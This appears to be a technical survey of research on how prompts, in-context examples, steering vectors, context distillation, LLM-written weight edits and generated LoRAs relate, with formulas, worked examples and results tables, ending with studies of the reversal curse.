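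Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with 25 different example counts, from 0 to 128, and 33 steering strengths, from −10 to 10. Each example in the prompt was an earlier exchange in which the assistant gave the persona's answer. They extracted steering vectors using Panickssery and colleagues' method and added them at the layer where steering worked best. For each example count, they sampled 100 prompts and averaged the probability of the persona's answer.

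Another experiment used a task with three answers, in which the model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The labels in the examples were rotated, so a positive sentence no longer had the label "positive". The steering vector was the difference between activations with rotated labels and with ordinary ones.

### Steering as a prior, examples as evidence

Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as a Bayesian predictor, like the ones in the regression studies, but with only two possibilities: the persona c applies, or it doesn't (c′). For a prompt x, Bayes's rule gives

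log [P(c|x) / P(c′|x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x|c) / P(x|c′)]

The left side is the log odds of the persona, which are 0 at a probability of 50% and −4 at about 2%. The first term on the right is the prior, and the second is the evidence from the prompt.

Every example fits the persona, but Bigelow and colleagues give each successive example less weight. In earlier studies, a model's loss on the nth example fell roughly as A/n^α, so they let the weight fall in the same way. The total weight of N examples is then about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), which they write as γN^(1−α). If all examples counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N.

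For steering, they assume that the log odds are a linear function of the activation h, say w·h plus a constant. Adding m·v to h then changes the log odds by m(w·v), or a·m for short. This shift is the same for every prompt, which is why they count it as a change in the prior. Together the two parts give

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the prior without steering. The persona's answer becomes the more probable one when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

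N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The log odds are then m − 4 + √N, so the switch comes at (4 − m)² examples. The table gives the probability of the persona's answer.

| Examples | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 64 | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

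The model switches to the persona after 16 examples without steering, 9 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2. Steering against the persona at strength −1 delays the switch to 25 examples. One unit of steering always adds 1 to the log odds, but it raises the probability by 3 percentage points with no examples and by 23 points with 16 examples. A vector that seems to have almost no effect in a short conversation could therefore change the answer in a longer one.

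### How well the formula fits

The researchers fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α separately for each model and dataset. They left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths from the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for switching points. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 in Qwen, and both were 0.97 in Gemma.

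The formula also worked in other cases. Llama 3.1 70B matched the personas after only a few examples, and the correlation for its probabilities was again 0.98. The sentiment task took many more examples than the personas, and its correlation was 0.96. For traits that models readily accept, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

Four fitted parameters are few for the 725 averages in each dataset, but the correlations for the probabilities somewhat overstate how good the fit is. Many of the averages are close to 100%, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit, and most of the held-out steering strengths lay between strengths used in the fit. The switching points are a harder test because they fall where the curve is steep.

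The most informative part of the result is that the vector moved the log odds by approximately the same amount regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. The formula therefore needs no term for an interaction between steering and examples.

### Where the formula fails

At large strengths, the formula predicts near certainty. With the numbers above, it gives 99.8% for strength 10 and no examples. In the experiment, however, the probability of the persona's answer went to about 50% at large strengths, even with very long prompts. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to 29 of their 33 strengths and limit their claims to the range in which steering has a steady effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, this range was −3 to 3 for three of the personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two.

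*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer and again before the final output. If the stream is (3, 4) and the vector is (1, 0), adding 100 times the vector gives (103, 4), which points almost exactly along the vector. The paper proves that steering every position at a very large strength makes the output depend only on the vector, not on the prompt. The model would then give the same probability of yes to every statement. Since half the statements call for yes and half for no, it would match the persona 50% of the time.

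Averaging over 100 prompts also hides how the model behaves on any one of them. If the model switched abruptly at 5 examples in one prompt and at 20 in another, the average over many such prompts would still rise smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than raw data. The predicted switching point therefore describes the average over many prompts, and a particular conversation may switch much earlier or later.

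The restriction to two answers also matters, because one answer then gains whatever probability the other loses. Two-way log odds therefore can't describe what Taimeskhanov and colleagues found across a whole vocabulary, where the probability of most words related to the steered concept rises, peaks and then falls as steering strength increases, while a few words keep gaining.

Bigelow and colleagues used only one method to extract vectors, and the resulting vectors had no clear effect on phi-4-mini's behaviour. They suggest that the model may represent the concepts nonlinearly or not at all, or that the method may have missed the right direction. Training a vector might help distinguish between these explanations, since trained vectors often work where extracted ones fail.

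### A prompt as steering that varies by token

The persona experiment measured the probability of a single answer token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at what a prompt does to the activations throughout a longer answer. They took an answer that a model had written under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, and ran the model on it with and without the instruction. The difference at token i is

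Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction)

Adding Δᵢ to the uninstructed activation gives the instructed one, so any prompt can be written as steering. Like the rank-one theorem, this is true by construction. It is ordinary steering with a constant vector only if Δᵢ has the same direction and length at every token. For example, differences of (4, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0) at three tokens lie along one direction but vary in length, so no constant vector can reproduce them.

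In Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The large changes tended to come at sentence boundaries and at points where a sycophantic answer could diverge from an ordinary one.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore kept the single direction but let the strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + m·λ(h)·z, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + c)

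If w·h + c is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the module adds 2m·z at the first and nothing at the second. w, c and z were trained to make the activations without the instruction match those with it, using only answers in which the instruction had worked. One version had a module in a single layer, and another had one in every layer.

The match is measured by dividing the remaining error by the size of the prompt's own effect, so an unsteered model scores 1. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the version with a module in every layer had a lower error from layer 10 onwards than a reworded instruction for the same trait. That is a close match, but the comparison favours the modules because they were trained to match prompted activations and the reworded instruction was not.

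A constant vector added at one layer had an error above 1 at that layer, meaning it made the activations less like the prompted ones than no steering did. In later layers the error fell below 1. Constant vectors trained in every layer also came fairly close to the prompt. Later layers evidently turn some of the constant change into one that varies between tokens, which may be why constant vectors work as well as they do. Prompts and vectors may also act in similar layers. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer used for single-layer steering was either the last one where the prompt made a large contribution or the one after it.

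The single direction was not enough for every instruction, and training barely reduced the error for several kinds of formatting instruction. On these tasks, modules trained only to make the right output more probable usually followed the instructions better than modules trained to copy the prompt's activations. So a module can produce the same behaviour as a prompt without reproducing the prompt's effect on the activations.

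Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* by comparing inputs instead of tokens. They gave three language models the same texts after different questions, such as one about a text's topic and one about its emotion, and did the same with images in three models that also process pictures. They then looked for a single map from the activations for the first question to those for the second. A constant shift explained the largest share of the change and altered behaviour substantially. But a shift moves all the texts together, so it can't bring the joyful ones closer to each other. An affine map, which multiplies each activation by a matrix and adds a vector, nearly recovered the arrangement that the second question produced. It also made the answers more accurate, and a nonlinear map improved on it only slightly. The prompts in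 the study contained instructions but no examples.

### What the shared formula implies about the mechanism

Bigelow and colleagues describe their result as a common Bayesian mechanism that links prompting and steering. The evidence for a common formula is good, but the formula does not require the model to do anything Bayesian. It is a logistic regression on m and N^(1−α). The same equation would hold if the examples and the vector separately pushed the gap between the yes and no scores in the same direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the S-shaped effect of steering strength in a simplified model without Bayesian priors or evidence, and found it in most of their tests on eleven language models. The exponent α also comes from measured learning curves, not from Bayes's rule, which makes the log-odds linear in N if the examples count equally.

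One of Bigelow and colleagues' own results fits poorly with a simple version of the shared mechanism. They extracted new vectors from prompts that already contained examples. The similarity of these vectors to the original dropped suddenly with the first example, but it should have stayed high if examples only moved the model along a fixed persona direction. The new vectors also had weaker effects than the original when rescaled to equal length, and the researchers could not explain why.

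A theorem in *One Token Can Be Enough* links the two methods more directly, for a single attention head. Suppose the head gives an existing token a weight of 1 and an added prompt token a weight of 3, before the weights are scaled to sum to one, and copies the values 2 and 6 from them. Together they contribute the same as one token with weight 4 and value (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/4 = 5. Under certain conditions, steering the existing token can give it exactly this combined weight and value. But if another query gives the two tokens equal weights, the required value is 4, and the same steering no longer matches the effect of adding the prompt token. The error grows as queries get further from those with an exact match, and in OLMo 3 7B it also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens. The theorem holds the rest of the context fixed, so it doesn't establish that the two methods are equivalent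 while a model writes an answer.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) reply directly to Bigelow and colleagues. They call the Bayesian view a useful abstraction but deny that the mechanisms are equivalent. They prove that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering. Prompts are discrete, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector will almost certainly not produce one of those points. This rules out very little, because a prompt could still produce an activation so close to the steered one that the difference had no effect. Mishra and colleagues leave that question to later work.

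Their experiments on small models are more relevant to the mechanism. As they added examples, the behaviour became more like that of the steered model, but the activations moved further from the steered ones. But total distance is a crude measure, because a long prompt also changes the activations in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose steering changes an activation by (1, 0) and many examples change it by (1, 3). The examples match the effect of steering in the first coordinate, yet the activation with examples is 3 away from the steered one, while the activation without examples is only 1 away.

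A better test would measure the activation only along the direction of the steering vector. If the formula describes a shared mechanism, N examples should move the activation in that direction about as far as steering at strength γN^(1−α)/a does. In the worked example, sixteen examples should be equivalent to strength 4, and subtracting that much of the vector should cancel their effect. The formula predicts that this subtraction will restore the original answers even if the mechanisms differ, so the answers alone can't show whether the mechanism is shared. Researchers would also have to check that the examples move the activation that far, and that blocking only this movement stops the examples from working.

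## Moving a behaviour from the prompt into the weights

If a prompt acts like a weight update, one should be able to make that update, delete the prompt and get the same answers. The rank-one theorem doesn't show that this is possible, because it requires a different weight change for every token, while a practical conversion uses one fixed change for all later inputs. To test a conversion, one can compare the converted model's answers with the prompted model's on inputs not used in the conversion. If the answers differ, the change missed something the prompt does. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the two models work the same way, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers.

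### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model without a prompt to give the outputs it gives with the prompt. Askell and colleagues used it for value alignment in 2021, and Snell and colleagues applied it to worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in 2022. The original model answers a query x with the context c in its prompt. Training then adjusts a copy that processes x alone. In the notation of Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, it minimises

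KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

where θ stands for the original weights, θ′ for the copy's weights and y for the answer. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the prompted model gives "common" a probability of 80% as the antonym of "rare" and "frequent" 20%. Fine-tuning on the pair rare and common would push "common" towards 100%, while distillation aims for 80%.

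If the training uses a single query, the copy can bring the divergence to zero by memorising one answer. Charakorn and colleagues therefore count a context as internalised only when the training covers many queries.

Skianis and Likas distilled their 16-shot prompts into Qwen2.5-0.5B for six tasks: antonyms, capital cities, past tenses, translation into French, doubling a number and adding seven. The distilled models got 88.0% of unseen items right on average, compared with 89.3% for the prompted model. They gave the same output as the prompted model on 82.9% of items, only slightly more than the 80.8% for models fully fine-tuned on the correct answers. The prompted model's outputs on these tasks are mostly the correct answers, so a model trained on them learns little beyond those answers.

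### Language models as weight editors

In weight-space programming, a large language model reads another network's weights and edits them directly, without gradient descent. Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced it in 2026. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes one of their results, in which GPT-6 Astra, in a single reply and without tools, wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the video game Breakout. The network scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

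Skianis and Likas used the method to replace prompts. They gave four frontier models, the editors (Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra), a Python session containing Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each editor received sixteen examples of a task and the exact format of the test prompts, and had to change the small model's weights so that it could do the task without examples. The editor could run the small model at most fifty times, on up to 64 texts each time, and the system rejected code that computed gradients. The instructions did not mention in-context learning or steering. Each editor had 18 runs, covering six tasks with three random choices of examples each.

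The table gives averages over the six tasks and the median number of weights changed. The row for Fable covers only completed runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Weights changed | Same output as the prompted model | Accuracy with "Q:" and "A:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-shot prompt | 89.3% | 0 | 100% | 89.1% |
| Edits by Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 8,512 | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| Trained rank-1 update | 88.2% | 4.4 million | 82.7% | 48.1% |
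| Context distillation | 88.0% | 494 million | 82.9% | 61.9% |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 22 million | 81.0% | 59.6% |
| Rank-1 formula, no training | 12.8% | 8.7 million | 12.4% | 13.5% |

The last row is an attempt to turn the theorem of Dherin and colleagues into a fixed edit. Skianis and Likas computed the rank-one update for each of the sixteen examples, averaged the updates and added the result to two MLP matrices in one layer. The edited model gave the right capital 58.8% of the time and the right antonym 11.3% of the time, but no correct translations or sums. Low rank can't fully explain these scores, since a trained rank-1 update reached 88.2%. The exact theorem also adds the context's effect to the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP, and it corrects every layer, but the edit did neither. Skianis and Likas acknowledge that a better implementation might score higher. The result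 is therefore stronger evidence against this shortcut than against the theorem.

Most of the agreement with the prompted model comes from correct answers, which any accurate model would share. Two models that are each right about 89% of the time, with unrelated errors, would both be right on about 79% of items. The edited and fine-tuned models agreed with the prompted one only a few percentage points more often than that. When the prompted model was wrong, the edited models repeated its wrong answer 12 to 20% of the time, and the fine-tuned models 13 to 18%.

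### A detector and a task vector

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an editor may find a successful edit by search instead of understanding. A better score doesn't distinguish between the two, so Skianis and Likas examined the edits themselves.

Each MLP in Qwen2.5-0.5B has 4,864 hidden units. One row of the matrix W_gate and one row of W_up determine how strongly a unit responds to its input x, and one column of W_down is the vector it adds to the residual stream. The edit that the editors wrote most often sets these to

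W_gate row = W_up row = αk

W_down column = v / (α·silu(α))

Here v is the task vector, which the editors measured by running the model with and without examples. α is a constant, and silu(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is the nonlinear function in this MLP. The vector k is a detector: k·x is about 1 at the end of an "Input:" and "Output:" prompt and about 0 elsewhere. The unit then adds

v · (k·x) · silu(α(k·x)) / silu(α)

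With α = 5, the edit adds all of v when k·x is 1, 23% of v when k·x is 0.5, and 0.6% when k·x is 0.1. The detector therefore limits the edit's effect on ordinary text. Perplexity hardly changed with the detector, but it did change with the constant edits that had none.

Based on the editors' explanations, a separate language model classified 89 of 138 runs as using the addition of a task vector as their main strategy. In 95 runs, the editor used the term "task vector" or "function vector" without prompting, so the editors were mostly applying a published idea.

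A count based on the weights is more conservative. Of 87 finished runs, 32 contained the full construction and another 17 changed only W_down. In both groups, the change to the residual stream had a median cosine similarity of 0.96 with the measured task vector. Skianis and Likas then applied only this recognisable part of each edit, which preserved at least 90% of the accuracy in 37 of 47 runs. In 28 of the 47, however, the edit had no other part, so the test could not have failed. It succeeded in nine of the remaining 19.

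Some successful edits produced the behaviour quite differently from the prompt. For translation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model that the researchers tested separately, copied the input vectors of "English" and "French" over those of "Input" and "Output". Qwen then treated the query as an English word to be translated into French, and got 83.7% right. On Llama 3.2 1B, Gemini's edits for the two arithmetic tasks scored 100%, while the prompt scored 83% and 81%. The cosine between these edits' effect on the activations and the prompt's effect was about zero.

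### Unfinished runs and the editors' own knowledge

Fable finished 16 of its 18 runs within the limit of 80 turns. Its average rises from 88.5% to 89.7% when all 18 are scored as Fable left them, but this increase is misleading because one unfinished edit scored 99.3% at adding seven while raising perplexity on ordinary text from 17 to 874. Opus finished 14 runs, and its average falls from 90.4% to 80.5% when all 18 count, which is below every fine-tuning method. Gemini's average, with 150 turns, falls from 93.0% to 87.6%. GPT-6 Astra finished every run and averaged 92.6%.

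A more serious problem for the comparison is that the editors can already produce many antonyms and capitals on their own. In 34 of the 69 runs that Skianis and Likas checked, the editor typed in its own task pairs, a median of 72. GPT-6 Astra typed in none, but for one arithmetic task it generated every input from 0 to 999 and computed the answers in code.

Skianis and Likas repeated the experiment but banned any pairs beyond the sixteen. Gemini's accuracy was then 85.8% and Astra's 81.0%, compared with 86.5 to 88.2% for the fine-tuning methods. They tested Fable on only one choice of examples, where it scored 79.5%, compared with 85.5 to 87.5% for fine-tuning. The extra pairs also helped fine-tuning, raising LoRA's accuracy from 87.9% to 90.7%.

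In another variant, Gemini received only the sixteen inputs and a one-sentence description of the task, and its finished edits still scored 94% on unseen items. An edit can therefore succeed without the information in the worked examples, so its success is a poor test of whether that information moved from the prompt to the weights.

### New wordings

The prompt and its replacements differed most in accuracy when the test prompts used "Q:" and "A:" instead of "Input:" and "Output:". The prompt scored 89%, the trained rank-1 update 48% and Fable's edits 13%.

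The edits were so sensitive because their detectors respond mainly to the format and much less to the task. On the task an edit was written for, its strongest unit had a median activation of 6.1, compared with 4.0 on the other tasks, which share the format, and 0.00 on ordinary text. The detectors mostly stay inactive under a new format. Even an example of the right task can interfere, because it changes the detector's input activation. Putting one example before the query lowered the edited models' accuracy by 5 to 18 points, and further examples restored it.

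Edits that depend on the same format can also disrupt each other. In one run, Gemini added an edit for capitals to a model that already had one for antonyms. The antonym edit's weights did not change, but accuracy on antonyms fell from 90.5% to zero. The new edit had replaced the input vectors of the format words with those of "Country" and "Capital", so the model treated every query as a country.

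To see whether the editors could avoid the problem, Skianis and Likas told Astra that the score would be the average over four wordings, which they listed.

| Wording | Edits for one wording | Edits for four wordings |
|---|---|---|
| "Input:" and "Output:" | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| "Q:" and "A:" | 12.8% | 84.7% |
| An arrow after the query | 4.7% | 59.0% |
| "word:" and "answer:" | 19.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 32.3% | 77.9% |

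The prompt averaged 87.9% on the same wordings. Broader coverage required larger edits. The median number of changed weights rose from about 546,000 to 8.7 million, and perplexity rose from 17.5 to 19.9.

The improvement mostly did not extend beyond the listed wordings. The edits made for four wordings scored 20.9% on the five new wordings that LoRA and full fine-tuning had handled poorly, and that no editor knew about. This is about as low as the fine-tuned models scored and far below the prompt's score. Much of the original failure came from telling the editors to optimise for one format, but covering four formats didn't make the behaviour independent of format.

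### Training towards the prompt's activations

Context distillation and ordinary fine-tuning both train on outputs, so the model can learn to produce them in a new way. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) also trained on activations. The paper first compared the attention outputs of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models given examples in the prompt with those of models fine-tuned on the same examples. These outputs were more similar in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

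The method's first step is to record the attention outputs in every layer while the model answers with examples in its prompt, then train a LoRA to produce the same outputs without the examples. The second step is to fine-tune the resulting model on the correct answers. All the methods used the same data. When one example served as the query, the others went into the prompt.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B with four examples. The financial test used models trained on film reviews from SST-2.

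| Test | Prompt | Fine-tuning only | Matching only | Matching, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.4% | 65.2% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| Financial sentiment | 41.9% | 68.4% | 71.3% | 82.4% |
| GSM8K | 76.4% | 70.9% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Algebra | 60.4% | 50.4% | 47.8% | 55.3% |
| Science questions | 37.5% | 35.0% | 6.9% | 40.8% |

Matching before fine-tuning gave better results than fine-tuning alone in 14 of 15 comparisons with this model and number of examples. On the classification tasks, it also left the model's confidence at least as close to its accuracy as fine-tuning alone did.

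Matching without fine-tuning tests more directly whether a LoRA can do what the prompt does. Its accuracy was close to the prompt's on SST-2 and GSM8K, so one LoRA can reproduce much of the examples' effect on those tasks. On the science questions, which required written answers, it scored below the unadapted model's 15.4%.

In another experiment, closer to context distillation, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers the prompted model had written, and it reached 66.4% on GSM8K. Adding the activation loss raised this to 77.0%, though both results varied widely between runs. The activations therefore seem to contain useful information that a few sampled answers do not.

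The weight changes from fine-tuning alone were almost orthogonal to those from matching. When fine-tuning followed matching, the weight changes shared about 39% of their subspace with those from matching alone. Mishra and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning practically can't reach the weights that matching finds. These results don't support so strong a conclusion, because the two-step runs began from those weights and would naturally stay close to them. As with the steering vectors of Wang and colleagues, low overlap alone doesn't show that the mechanisms differ.

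### Why similarity depends on where one measures it

These differences seem hard to reconcile with another of Skianis and Likas's results. They compared changes to the residual stream after the last layer with the change that examples make. The cosines were between 0.72 and 0.82 for the fine-tuned models, and between 0.67 and 0.87 for the models that the editors had changed. Yet Gröger and colleagues found that the shared components of examples and LoRA were nearly at right angles at every depth.

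The two studies measured different quantities. For LoRA, Gröger and colleagues' shared component is what the adapter itself adds at a layer, while Skianis and Likas measured the total change up to that layer. Suppose the examples add (1, 0, 0) in an early layer and a LoRA adds (0, 1, 0). A later layer then adds the first two coordinates and writes three times their sum into the third. The total changes are now (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), which have a cosine of 0.9, although the two original additions have a cosine of zero.

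Gröger and colleagues' measurements of total change follow this pattern for both LoRA and their trained constant vectors. On the traits and transformations, the constant vectors had median cosines of at most 0.03 with the shared component of the examples, but by the ninth decile of the layers, the total changes had cosines of about 0.5.

Some similarity in the late layers is almost unavoidable, because the last activation determines the next token and the models usually give the same answer. Averaged over all the layers they affected, the changes made by LoRA, context distillation and full fine-tuning had cosines of only 0.41 to 0.43 with the change made by the prompt. Fable's edits averaged 0.70, which is expected because the editor measures the prompt's vector and writes it into the weights. Mishra and colleagues also found agreement in the first layers, probably because they compared whole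 activations instead of changes. Early activations mostly reflect the current token, which was the same in both cases.

A high cosine doesn't guarantee the same answers either. Skianis and Likas wrote a script that always builds one detector unit with a task vector. Its edits had an average cosine of 0.87 with the prompt, tied for the highest of any method with a version of the script that omits the detector, but their accuracy was only 59.2%. The measure compares changes averaged over test items, so it doesn't capture effects of the examples that vary by query.

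An edit can also produce behaviour similar to the prompt's when its effect has a low cosine with the prompt's effect. In another experiment, the editors were tested on making Qwen2.5-1.5B solve GSM8K problems in steps without an instruction to do so. The unedited model scored 41%, or 60% with the phrase "Let's think step by step". One edit reached 64% and had a cosine of 0.95 with the phrase's effect, while another reached 57% with a cosine of 0.16.

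### LoRA weights generated from a text

Context distillation needs a separate training run for each context. Most of this training can be done in advance with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. *Text-to-LoRA* introduced one that generates a LoRA from a task description. Doc-to-LoRA, by Charakorn and colleagues, generates a LoRA from a document.

In the main experiments, Gemma-2-2B processes the document, and the hypernetwork takes the activations from every layer. For each layer, it condenses the activations of all the tokens into eight vectors and turns each vector into one row of A and one column of B. The resulting LoRA has rank 8 regardless of the document's length, unless the document is very long. The system processes very long documents in pieces and joins the resulting LoRAs, so five pieces give rank 40.

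Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on about 3.2 million texts with questions about them. The loss was the context distillation formula, with the document in the original model's prompt and the generated LoRA in the copy. Halfway through training, this loss gave a score of 0.819 on the reading test SQuAD, compared with 0.763 for ordinary next-token training. Both scores are relative to Gemma's score with the document in its prompt.

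On 100 SQuAD questions, the finished system scored 0.866 and took about a tenth of a second per passage. Distilling each passage separately, with 100 generated questions, scored 0.650 and took over ten minutes. Distilling on the test question itself scored 0.988, but a real user's question wouldn't be available in advance. On long documents, the system scored 0.857 on one benchmark but only about 0.5 on two others.

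The generated weights also affected answers to questions unrelated to the text. Charakorn and colleagues replaced the SQuAD passages with the sentence "You are a useful assistant." Gemma scored 0.201 on the questions with that sentence in its prompt, 0.211 after ordinary context distillation, and 0.096 with a LoRA generated from the sentence. The researchers suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because all its training questions were. The model can apparently ignore an irrelevant text more easily in its prompt than in one of these LoRAs.

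Other researchers have built on the approach. *SHINE* reuses the frozen language model's weights inside the hypernetwork. *vSFT* (2026) uses generated LoRAs to update an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's written feedback.

*Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) compared LoRAs generated by Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE with LoRAs fine-tuned on individual documents. The fine-tuned LoRAs for different documents were nearly orthogonal to each other, while the generated ones were more closely aligned and concentrated in fewer directions. A substantial part of each generated LoRA may therefore be similar for every document, such as a general push to answer from a stored text. This would help explain the harm to unrelated questions. It could be tested by subtracting the average generated LoRA from each one and asking the same questions again.

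## Learning the same material from the prompt or by training

Researchers compare learning from a prompt with learning from ordinary fine-tuning by putting material in the prompt of one copy of a model, fine-tuning another copy on the same material, and giving both the same test. Context distillation, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, uses the prompted model's answers as the training target.

The material has to be new, or the model could answer from what it learned in pretraining. Researchers therefore often invent it and check that the unadapted model does no better than chance on the questions. Both methods get the same data, but the comparison doesn't equalize computation. Fine-tuning takes more computation before the first question, while a long prompt takes more for every question.

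### One fact through both routes

Learning from the prompt and learning by training differ most in reversing facts. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" usually failed questions that required going from B to A, which they called the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on the invented fact that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" would usually fail to name her when asked who directed it.

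Fine-tuning on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" makes the film's title more probable after the words that precede it. The name comes first, so the model never has to predict it from the title, and training does not directly make the name more probable as the answer to "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?"

If the sentence is in the prompt, the name appears before the question. The tokens of the title come after the name, so attention heads can already have copied information about the name to them. Heads at the last position can then match the title in the question with the title in the sentence and retrieve the name. Gao and Gao traced this kind of lookup for made-up labels, but they did not study reversals.

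In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities, along with the reversals of all but 200 of those facts. The models could recall the facts in the trained direction, and they could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. But when the fact was not in the prompt, their accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was close to zero, so they did not apply their ability to reverse to the facts they had stored.

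Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether the missing prediction causes the failure. In one type of training, each example contained a sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the full sentence. When the name was blank, the model had to infer it from the title. The table gives accuracy on reversals that were not in the training data, although the models had seen other facts in both directions.

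| Facts | Ordinary next-token training | With blanked copies | With blanked copies that always show the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relations | Near 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | Near 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is strong evidence that a model learns a reversal only if training makes it predict the first item from the second. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes reversal failures to token order, and rules out a failure to understand inverse relations as the cause. When the training data contained both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly the same.

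Other changes to the training data help less reliably. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), the best dataset brought reversal accuracy to 50%. Early in training, the models learned a shortcut and answered a question about Bob's wife with "Bob".

### Invented facts in Gemini

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on a wider range of inferences, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on each dataset for 200 to 1,000 steps or put the dataset in the prompt of the instruction-tuned model. They scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to several options, without listing them in the question. The wrong options were correct answers to other questions in the dataset, so the model couldn't rule them out just because they were unfamiliar.

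Besides the celebrities, they used three datasets of nonsense words:

- Comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", with tests on the reverse ("glon are less dangerous than femp").
- Syllogisms, in which two statements imply a third. If all X include Y and all Y include Z, then all X include Z.
- A hierarchy of 110 categories with properties, modelled on real ones. "Gruds" stood for dogs and "abmes" for mammals, for example.

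The hierarchy had four tests. The first reworded trained facts, the second reversed them, and the third tested syllogisms. For the fourth, the training data gave only a category's parent, and the model had to infer everything else about the category.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Dataset in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Near 100% |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Lower | Somewhat higher |
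| Syllogisms | Above chance | Much higher |
| Hierarchy, reworded | Lower | Somewhat higher |
| Hierarchy, reversed | Above chance | Clearly higher |
| Hierarchy, syllogisms | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Hierarchy, held-out categories | Low | Barely higher |

The near-zero score on the celebrities slightly exaggerates the problem, because it is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model gave a higher probability to names it had been trained to produce, whatever the question. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, removed this bias by also training the model to output random names from the dataset, but reversals remained hard.

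Fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals in the hierarchy. If the training data include "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings", a model may connect eagles with birds through the wings, without reversing the first statement. Lampinen and colleagues tested this explanation in their small transformers. The models did fairly well on reversals when the data contained strong associations of this kind, and worse when the researchers weakened them. Fine-tuning can also succeed when many facts support one conclusion, as with the LoRA that identified "City 12345" from its distances to other cities.

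Putting the dataset in the prompt had weaknesses too. Accuracy fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer contexts caused interference. This probably removed few facts, since the documents repeated much of the same information, but it meant that the prompt and the training data did not contain exactly the same text.

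### Adding inferences to the training data

Since the model drew better inferences from its prompt, the researchers used the prompt to produce more training data. For each sentence, a model wrote rephrasings and reversals. It also read the whole dataset with one document singled out and wrote down what followed from that document combined with the others. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemini on the original text and these inferences.

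Fine-tuning with the added inferences brought accuracy on the reversed celebrities to about the level reached with the dataset in the prompt. It did better than the prompt on the nonsense comparisons and syllogisms, and on many of the hierarchy tests. Held-out categories remained difficult.

However, the model may be recalling these conclusions instead of drawing them. If the added text includes "the director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington", the test question is no longer a reversal. Chaudhry and colleagues checked this in Gemini 2.5 Flash with a second hierarchy, for which they added no inferences. On that hierarchy, the model trained on added inferences for the first did no better than one fine-tuned without any. They think its earlier advantage on strict reversals came from added text that matched the test questions.

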